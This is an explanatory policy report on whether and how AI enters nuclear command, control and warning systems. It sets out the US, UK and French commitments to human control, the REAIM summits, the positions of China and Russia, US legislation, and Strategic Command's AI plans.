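# AI in nuclear decision-making: the positions of NATO, its members and other European states

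## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to nuclear forces. Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s. Nuclear-armed states now want to add artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data, for tasks such as spotting missile launches, sorting intelligence and setting out options for a leader. The United States, Britain and France, the three NATO members with nuclear weapons, say that humans will keep control of those weapons whatever software they adopt. The other 29 members have no nuclear weapons but rely on the alliance's deterrent, and a few would help to deliver American nuclear bombs. Governments, parliaments and research institutes in Europe and North America disagree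 about what the promise of human control covers, whether AI in these systems makes nuclear war more or less likely, and whether states should agree on rules.

The question is practical because much of the equipment is old and governments are replacing it. American NC3 consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. Governments disclose little about where AI will go in the new systems. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, acknowledges that outside accounts of possible uses, including her own, involve some speculation.

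### From detection to launch

Most public knowledge of how nuclear decisions are made concerns the American procedure. Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructed it in *All the King's Weapons* for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, partly from interviews with a former commander of the US nuclear forces. The procedure begins either when the military alerts the president that an attack seems to be under way, or when the president contacts the military to raise the use of nuclear weapons. The steps are much the same in both cases, but an incoming attack limits the time available.

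The first step is detecting a launch. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it fires. Ground stations process the data and send it to the US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Conventional software already does much of this work. A machine-learning model could filter the growing volume of sensor data, or search satellite images for signs that a launch is being prepared.

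Officers then have to judge whether the signal is real. Warning teams give their commanders an initial estimate of their confidence, and the system checks the signal against a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, usually radar. Five American radar sites do this job, two of them on the territory of other NATO members, in Britain and Greenland. They can detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. Software already combines data from the two sensors, and AI could combine data from more sources and estimate what kind of attack is coming. But the sensors can check each other only while they remain independent, and if one model interprets both, a single error can look like confirmation. Participants in exercises for the European Leadership Network study *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) made a similar point when they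 asked for separate warning systems that do not all rely on the same AI data sources.

If the warning still seems credible, duty officers bring progressively more senior people into an emergency conference, ending with the president. In an apparent mass attack, they would probably call him at once. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command would normally advise him, though any of them might be unreachable. At this stage, software mostly carries the call and displays the data. AI could provide more decision support, which means gathering, ranking or summarising information, or proposing options, for a person who decides.

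The president chooses from a book of strike options that planners and lawyers prepared well in advance. He can also ask for a new plan, or wait. Planners can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to plan one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives. AI planning tools could therefore give a president options that planners would not otherwise have had time to develop.

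To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves his identity but does not unlock any weapon. Checking it only requires comparing two strings of characters, so a learning system has little to add. The Pentagon centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need. Command aircraft can take over if the centre is destroyed. AI might help here by routing messages around damaged links or detecting intruders in the network. Saltini rates a fault in choosing a communication path as far less serious than a fault in advice to a leader.

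Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Five crews of two officers control each group of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire them. These missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about 15. After launch, a guidance computer steers each missile, and nobody can recall it. At this end of the process, AI could help find targets and improve accuracy.

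The disarmament researcher John Borrie compared NC3 to a dumb-bell in a chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection that Vincent Boulanin edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One weight is detection and warning, the other is everything that happens after the order, and both are heavily automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people have so far done themselves. Borrie worried that software would spread along the bar until it connected the two weights. Most of the uses of AI now under discussion, from merging sensor data to ranking options, are in assessment and decision.

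### Rules, trained models and language models

"AI" covers programs that work, and fail, in very different ways.

A rule-based program follows instructions that a person wrote, such as to raise an alarm if a reading crosses a threshold. NC3 has used such programs since the Cold War to plan the transmission of launch orders, guide missiles and handle warning data. They work well only in situations their designers foresaw. In 1983, for instance, the Soviet warning system reported reflections off clouds as five American missiles. But engineers can read the rules, so they can usually trace a fault to its cause and correct it.

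In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Deep learning, the dominant form today, arranges the parameters in many layers, and the largest models have billions or even trillions of parameters. Such a model may recognise a missile launcher in a photograph better than any hand-written program could. But engineers cannot tell from the parameters why it produced a given output, and they cannot list in advance the inputs on which it will fail. It may fail on a scene that differs only slightly from its training examples, or on one that an adversary has arranged to cause an error.

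This is a problem for any weapon, since armed forces want to predict how a system will behave before they field it. The problem is worse for nuclear warning because no country's sensors have ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers have to train and test models on simulated attacks, so the models do not learn anything the simulations leave out.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are deep-learning models trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans, so they seem suited to advising a commander. Their typical failure is the "hallucination", a confident statement with no basis in the data. Unlike an image classifier, which mislabels an object when it fails, a language model may produce a well-argued account of something that never happened, with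 nothing in the writing to show that it is false.

Saltini concludes that current deep-learning models are unfit for high-stakes uses such as nuclear decisions, though she sees benefits in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight. Other specialists give more weight to the gains from faster and better analysis. Models have improved a good deal since she wrote in early 2025, so her judgement of their reliability may be out of date. However, more capable models still lack data from real attacks to train on.

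### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's actions. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The American launch procedure works this way, since missiles are not launched without the president's order and crews to carry it out. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. An example would be a defence system that fired its own interceptors at incoming nuclear warheads while an operator watched and could halt it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts without approval and nobody can intervene, as would be the case with a machine that launched a retaliatory strike on sensor data alone. The Soviet system often known as Perimeter or Dead Hand came close to this, but by Borrie's account it left the last step to a few duty officers in a bunker.

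The vocabulary comes from debates about conventional weapons, where the action is an attack on a particular target. It fits less well when the machine produces a warning or a recommendation. A president who orders a strike because of a false warning is still formally in the loop, and so is an officer who approves whatever the screen shows. The officer's habit is an example of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the American advocacy group last reviewed in July 2026, notes that states have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

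### Who decides in Washington, London, Paris and NATO

In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may take advice, but he needs nobody's consent, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service, in a separate briefing on launch authority, thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The president is not obliged to consult allies, though the same briefing quotes the Defense Department as saying that he "may consult with U.S. allies", depending on the crisis.

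In Britain, the prime minister decides whether to use nuclear weapons. All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In France, the president decides, as head of the armed forces, and the weapons are on submarines and aircraft. Both governments publish much less than the US government about the steps between a warning and an order.

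Other allies take part through nuclear sharing. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and some allies train pilots and maintain aircraft to deliver them. NATO does not confirm the locations, but independent researchers generally list Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard the bombs in peacetime, and no allied aircraft could use one unless the American president released it. The host government would also have to send its own aircrew. A mission would take at least hours to prepare and fly, so it would be far less rushed than a response to a missile warning.

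Allies discuss these matters in the Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966. Its members are the defence ministers of every NATO country except France, which chooses not to take part. The group works by consensus on nuclear policy, on the forces assigned to the alliance and on their safety and communications, but it does not command any forces. Under NATO's stated procedure, a nuclear-sharing mission would need the group's explicit political approval and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. No crisis has tested whether 31 governments could agree in time. The three nuclear allies do not need the group's approval to use their national forces, though other members can influence their decisions through consultation beforehand.

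### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming strike but before the warheads land. The argument for having this option is that American land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations an enemy knows, so a large strike could destroy many of them if the president waits. Once launched, however, the missiles cannot be recalled.

A missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Detection, radar confirmation, the conference, the order and the launch all have to happen within that time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

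Submarines ease the pressure to decide quickly because an enemy cannot easily find them at sea. A state that relies on them can absorb an attack, establish who was responsible and respond hours or days later. Britain is in this position, and so largely is France, which gave up its land-based missiles in the 1990s. The United States also has submarines, as well as bombers that can leave their bases early in a crisis, so an American president could also choose to wait. Even a state without silos may have reason to hurry, because an attack might kill its leader or cut the links to its forces. A hidden submarine is of limited use if no order can reach it, which is one reason British commanders carry sealed letters.

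American specialists disagree about how dangerous launch under attack is. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that current policy could force a president "into a dangerous corner". Defenders reply that the president is free to wait, that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Because minutes matter in launch under attack, AI that confirmed or dismissed a warning sooner would be more useful to Washington than to London or Paris, but there would also be less time for anyone to catch its mistakes.

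### How the debate developed

Cold War planners faced an earlier version of the same problem. In the 1950s the US Air Force tried out a computer-controlled air defence against Soviet bombers. Long-range missiles were much harder to shoot down and gave less warning, so both superpowers concentrated on radars, satellites and the computers to connect them. Borrie reads the record as showing that until the 1980s they were reluctant to leave the higher judgements to machines, except in special cases such as missile defence, and that they had good reason to be after a run of false alarms. Scholars of accidents, among them Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan, warned more generally that small faults in a complex, tightly connected system can combine in ways no designer foresaw. Backup components do not always help, because they make the system more complex.

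Advances in machine learning during the 2010s revived interest in the subject. SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo between May 2018 and February 2019, and the Stockholm meeting led to Boulanin's volume, which set out the views of 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. Their main concern was that armed forces would overlook how brittle the technology was, and some feared that governments would relax their safety standards to keep up with rivals. They dismissed the idea that machines would seize control of the arsenal. They also warned that a state that believed an opponent's AI could defeat its ability to retaliate might change its doctrine or rush an untested system into service, even if that AI did not work. Several contributors thought that AI aggravated old risks more than it created new ones, so they recommended familiar remedies, such as lower alert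 levels and no-first-use pledges, alongside newer ones such as a binding agreement on human control of launch decisions.

The project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, June 2020), urged nuclear-armed states to agree on concrete limits. The SIPRI contributors wrote before ChatGPT and had in mind image recognition, sensor data and uncrewed vehicles, not a general-purpose program that could brief a head of government. By November 2023, Saltini considered language models the most troubling candidates for use in NC3. She also found general confusion among policy specialists about what AI is and how its different types would affect NC3.

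## The joint American, British and French commitment to human control

The United States, Britain and France first made this commitment jointly in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a three-page working paper they issued on 29 July 2022. They wrote it for a conference in New York that August to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that limits nuclear weapons to five states and commits its parties to pursue disarmament. In the paper, the three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons. Much of the later diplomacy on the subject has aimed to get other states to accept that sentence or a shorter one like it.

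The paper does not mention AI. The pledge is the seventh of nine items in a list of ways to reduce nuclear risk, and the governments introduced it as "consistent with long-standing policy". Since it names no technology, it applies to AI as it does to any other automation, but it does not specify which uses of AI would break it.

### Why the three wrote the paper, and what else is in it

In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (the P5: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) had jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The three allies presented their paper as a way of carrying out the January statement, accused Russia of "reckless nuclear actions" and asked it to return to the commitments its president had made. They also linked the paper to their disarmament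 obligations under the NPT. Nothing in the paper suggests that a particular AI project prompted the pledge.

Most of the other commitments are familiar from arms control. The three states backed the treaty banning nuclear tests, reaffirmed their own moratoriums on test explosions and called for negotiations to end the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. They said they do not aim their weapons at any other state's territory and that they guard against accidental or unauthorised detonation. They offered to help set up secure communication lines between the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states. They meant from the start for other states to adopt the list, and said they were ready to work with them on similar measures that the whole conference could endorse.

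The three governments also promised procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in the SIPRI paper *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, take this promise and the human-control pledge together to suggest some self-restraint over AI in NC3, as well as backup measures against accidental use. That reading is reasonable, but it goes further than the governments did. A supporter of AI could cite the same promise to argue for software that analyses a warning faster.

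### How the sentence came about

In early 2021, at least a year before the joint commitment, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission, an American advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China about AI's effect on crises, according to the Arms Control Association.

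Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed an American statement on human control in mid-2021. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalled that Defense Department officials found the idea "weird". He said the statement got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main document on nuclear policy, almost because they "had bigger fish to fry". If his memory is right, officials treated it as a statement of principle without working out what it would mean for each part of the nuclear system.

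Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the US National Security Council, said in the same interview that the posture review came first and that Britain and France adopted versions later that year. But the American review was published last, in October 2022, after Britain's own pledge in June and the joint paper in July. Vaddi could still be right about where the wording started, because drafting in Washington may well have been under way long before October.

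### The clause that disappeared in 2023

The United States next tried to extend the allies' commitment to other states. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. There the State Department published a political declaration on the military use of AI, with non-binding guidelines that it hoped other states would sign. One guideline, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, repeated the 2022 commitment but applied it to states in general, beginning "States should maintain human control and involvement". DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described the guideline as keeping AI from any involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, which was a misreading because people can control a process in which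 software takes part.

No other country publicly signed this version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The State Department revised the text, removing the nuclear guideline, and relaunched it in November 2023. That month, 31 nations had joined, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). A year later the total was 58.

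Su and colleagues attribute the removal to American consultations with allies, citing Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins, who said at the launch that the subject needed "much more discussion". This explanation does not identify which allies had doubts or what the doubts were. A government without nuclear weapons may have seen little point in promising to control them, or worried about seeming to approve of them. Over 60 governments accepted almost the same sentence ten months later, which suggests that few objected to the principle.

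Some of the declaration's remaining guidelines still matter for nuclear systems. Under them, states should have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", train users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off systems that misbehave. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. They also quote an American fact sheet stating that the norms "apply across military domains", which include nuclear forces. But the guidelines describe good practice in building and running software, and none requires a person to approve a launch. CNAS urged Washington to seek agreement on the missing clause.

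### The case for a promise about outcomes

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. He called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and said that a commitment to it would be especially welcome from all of the P5 (Rai, 2024, *AI must not be allowed to control nuclear weapons*). Dean was asking for a public statement, without a treaty or inspectors, and current and former American officials have defended that modest aim on several grounds.

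The 2022 commitment is to keep people in control, whatever technology is used, so a government can start complying as soon as it makes the commitment. Negotiators of a ban on particular techniques would first have to agree on what counts as AI, then revise their definition as the technology changed. The 2022 commitment predates ChatGPT but applies to language models without amendment.

The commitment also requires no inspections. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they could not check the software inside a warning centre without learning secrets that no nuclear-armed state would share. Vaddi calls how each country is bringing AI into its armed forces "a well-kept secret". If states had to solve verification first, they might have no commitment for many years. A rival can easily copy a public statement, and once several governments have made one, any of them would find it harder to defend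 a fully automatic launch system to allies or to its own officers.

The commitment also allows AI that helps leaders. McGuire says people sometimes misstate it as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection, but would reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. In the fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote, the State Department argued more broadly that better and faster information can help commanders avoid unintended escalation.

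These advantages are real, but most have drawbacks. Because the promise requires no inspection, a government could break it without outsiders noticing. The pledge covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as the decision itself. Early warning is one of those actions, so the use of AI there, which McGuire welcomes, is compatible with the pledge only if people also keep control of the warning. The three governments have not explained how much control that requires. Vaddi himself says that "you really get into hard stuff" when turning the statements into practice.

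### From Seoul to A Coruña

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action that revived the allies' 2022 wording almost exactly (REAIM 2024). In paragraph 5, supporters called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, and added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That phrase allowed governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons to sign without seeming to accept them as permanent.

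South Korea's Foreign Ministry counted 61 supporting states. Nearly 100 countries took part, according to Fortune (2024). Four of the 61, the three allies and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Carnegie Council (2024), an American ethics institute, dismissed the Blueprint's general principles as the lowest common denominator, and that seems fair for a line such as "AI applications should be ethical and human-centric". The nuclear paragraph was more of an achievement, because a fourth nuclear-armed state and 57 states without nuclear weapons now backed a promise that three governments had made about their own weapons.

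The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*, whose 28 paragraphs do not mention nuclear weapons. The closest passage calls for decision support systems to "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and lets the degree of human involvement depend on the circumstances.

The A Coruña declaration also drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, as Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By July 2026, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries, including Britain, France and Pakistan but not the United States, China or Russia. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 endorsed the text, including all five likely hosts of American nuclear bombs. The eight that did not are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, the three Baltic states,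 Montenegro and North Macedonia.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, links the lost momentum to Washington's worsening relations with Beijing and with Europe, including tension over Greenland. Harjani and Liu note that the summits' own expert commission had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are not surprised that the summit ignored this recommendation, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. As further evidence, they cite the three nuclear allies' votes against Resolution 80/23, a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

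This explains why nobody took up the treaty proposal, but not why the non-binding sentence disappeared, since Britain, France and Pakistan had all accepted it in Seoul. The allies also still supported it. In their national reports for the 2026 NPT review conference, France recalled the 2022 commitment and the United States restated its own version. The A Coruña signatories described their text as building on the Blueprint, so the Seoul wording still stands, but they missed a chance to develop it.

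The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggests that middle powers should continue the summits regardless of how much the United States and China take part. That could work for training and shared good practice, but it would do less for a promise about nuclear weapons, which depends on the states that own them.

### How China and Russia answered

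In February 2024, three months before Dean's appeal, China urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty against using nuclear weapons first. It attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Blueprint. GZERO Media noted in *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to reserve nuclear decisions for humans.

The position changed two months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments put those words in their public summaries of the meeting. Vaddi says American officials had worked on this for a couple of years. He would not call it an agreement, but he counts the same sentence in two summaries as a win by the standards of arms control diplomacy between the two countries. McGuire remarked that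 Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, whereas the allies' pledge also covers the actions that inform and execute it. The narrower wording may have been easier for China to accept.

China returned to the subject in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, calling for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This broader statement covers weapons in general and does not single out the decision to use nuclear ones.

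Russia has made only separate statements on human control. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it described human control over weapons that use AI as "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. This objection suits a government that wants to avoid restrictions, but it also partly applies to the allies' commitment, since they have never defined "control and involvement". In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, Russia went further, stating that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders.

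All five nuclear-weapon states have endorsed human control in some form, as have India and Pakistan. This suggests the allies were right that rivals could copy a simple promise without inspections. The rivals took about four years to do so, and they copied only the general idea, in wording that each chose or negotiated. The Arms Control Association calls the result a "broad but loose consensus". As of July 2026, it knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the principle.

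## The United States: a human in the loop, and more AI around the decision

Since 2022, administrations of both parties have promised to keep a human "in the loop" when a president decides to use nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the armed forces have asked for more AI in the warning, analysis and planning that precede such a decision. The promise allows this because it requires a person to take part but does not exclude software. Americans disagree mainly about how much AI should be used in the work around the decision, and about whether Congress should set the limits by law or leave them to presidents.

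### The commission's recommendation and the 2022 review

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted governments to let only people authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but it also expected machines to take over much of the work before that decision. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commission's description of how data on a target passes from a sensor, through a series of people, to the weapon that will fire at it. The commission expected AI to automate some of these steps first, and later to connect many sensors and weapons in a web-like network. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, reads this as a description of nuclear as well as conventional operations, and cites it as a warning. The commission was an advisory body, so neither its forecast nor its recommendation bound anyone.

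Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the statement he first suggested at the White House would have ruled out AI for nuclear decision-making. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration instead promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This wording is looser than McGuire's because it allows AI to contribute to a decision as long as a person is involved. It is also broader, because it covers the information that reaches the president and the steps that carry out his order.

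The document covers the subject in one sentence, in a paragraph on the risk of unintended escalation. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had already defined "in the loop" in 2012, but for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise particular targets. That definition is easy to apply to a missile crew but much harder to apply to "informing" a president, where a model might merge radar tracks or summarise intelligence and there is no target to authorise.

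A posture review is a statement of executive policy. It guides the armed forces for as long as the president wants, and a later president can replace it without congressional approval.

### Section 1638

Congress put a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual act that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The section makes it American policy that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

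The section is more durable than the review because a president cannot repeal a statute alone, but its clause on human action is narrower. The clause requires that people take part in executing an order, as launch crews now do, but does not mention the information behind the order. The president could rely on a program to determine which warning to believe or which strike to choose without violating that clause, as long as people then carried out his decision.

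The declaration is also weak as law, because it uses the word "should" and a statutory declaration of policy does not normally create a duty that a court would enforce. Its practical use is in oversight, where congressional committees can hold officials to it at hearings and when authorising money for new systems.

### What the Trump administration kept

For a few months in 2026 it was unclear whether the 2022 human-in-the-loop commitment was still policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March that he did not plan a formal posture review because the policy from President Trump's first term, set out in the 2018 review, was "very good", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The 2018 review did not include the commitment, so a return to that text would have left it out.

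The administration removed most of the doubt in May. In its national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" in both informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. At the conference, the United States cited the report as evidence of its openness and said it had held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

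The new sentence omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which a strict reader could take as a retreat. The 2022 wording seems to require a person at each critical step, whereas the 2026 wording might require only one person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation. That is the more natural reading, since the administration kept both "informing" and "executing" and gave no sign of wanting a change. The commitment it kept covers more than section 1638 requires.

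A national report is an assurance to other governments with no legal force, and the next administration could reword or drop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Congress can still scrutinise such commitments even though they need no Senate vote. The briefing, updated in November 2026, found it unclear whether Washington and Beijing had taken any steps in line with their 2024 affirmation of human control.

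### Congress after section 1638

Later defence bills contain a good deal about military AI but little specific to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey of national commitments lists nothing from Congress after section 1638.

In the negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2026, the two chambers agreed to create a committee of senior Pentagon leaders on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The committee's tasks include developing a strategy with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", according to the Institute for Law & AI. The committee must also analyse how advanced AI would affect operational commands if the Pentagon built it into its networks. Strategic Command is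 one of those commands, so the committee could choose to examine NC3.

The act also contains measures on data that attract little debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a new working group to help the department's systems exchange information. Such work matters because a model cannot combine data from many sensors until the sensors' owners have agreed on common formats.

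The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its bill for fiscal 2027, which it approved on 10 June 2026. According to the committee's summary, the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgement, testing requirements, a central record of incidents and a set of "prohibited uses", which the summary does not list. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee drew largely on proposals by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that it also endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

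O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to keep humans in authority over the lethal use of force. Such a provision might cover a nuclear strike, since that is a lethal use of force. But its supporters were mainly concerned with autonomous weapons and conventional targeting, and rules written for autonomous weapons fit nuclear decisions badly. One 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can identify, select or engage targets without further human intervention. Software that assesses a missile warning for a general does none of those things in the ordinary sense, though it may affect the outcome more than anything in the missile.

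An advocacy group's guide to the same Senate bill, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026), covers more than a dozen provisions on nuclear forces, from missile maintenance to two new shorter-range weapons. None of these provisions concerns AI. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it.

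The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It would set up a programme to report and fix faults in the department's AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate bill over the war with Iran and the level of spending. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong AI rules into the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

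### What Strategic Command wants

Both recent heads of Strategic Command have asked for more AI. General Anthony Cotton said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He also saw a chance to integrate conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. In Senate testimony quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

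Cotton also drew up a roadmap for NC3 technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) heard at the October confirmation hearing for his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, that the next commander would need to continue it. Senators have given NC3 high priority, and at another 2025 hearing one called it the "fourth leg of the triad", alongside missiles, submarines and bombers (transcript on the U.S. Strategic Command website).

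In March 2026 Correll told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. He linked this to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. In August he called for the military to treat data "as a strategic weapon, not a byproduct", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. The same report describes AI that could spot signs of change before a human analyst and give leaders more warning, along with decision-support and wargaming tools that could model missions quickly.

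These statements are broad, and only a few specific projects are on the public record, most of them in early warning. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses features such as speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether an object is a missile, so that operators can concentrate on the credible cases.

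Combining data from different sources is a more ambitious aim. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans in 2026 for software that would analyse satellite, radar and intelligence data together and find connections that analysts might miss. Finding connections is closer to judging what an adversary is doing than filtering tracks is, and it is harder to test because filtering is a narrow task with a fairly clear right answer.

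Agahi also describes uses that outside researchers have proposed. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. This is a more promising use of machine learning than judging whether an attack is under way, because test launches provide real examples of missiles in flight. Software could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings, which may mean that equipment is failing. Finding such faults matters because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms.

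Two other uses, network defence and strike planning, are further from the sensors. An error in network defence might disable a link or leave an attack undetected. An error in planning could reach the president as a recommendation. Demand for planning tools may soon grow. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon intends to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes in its guidance on nuclear use. A president who wants a wider choice of small strikes, suited to the circumstances, will need planners who can prepare them faster.

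### How much is in use

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, gave a different impression from Correll. They judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The department had recently used AI to support intelligence and planning in Iran. They said that nuclear work had continued, and gave cybersecurity for NC3 as an example.

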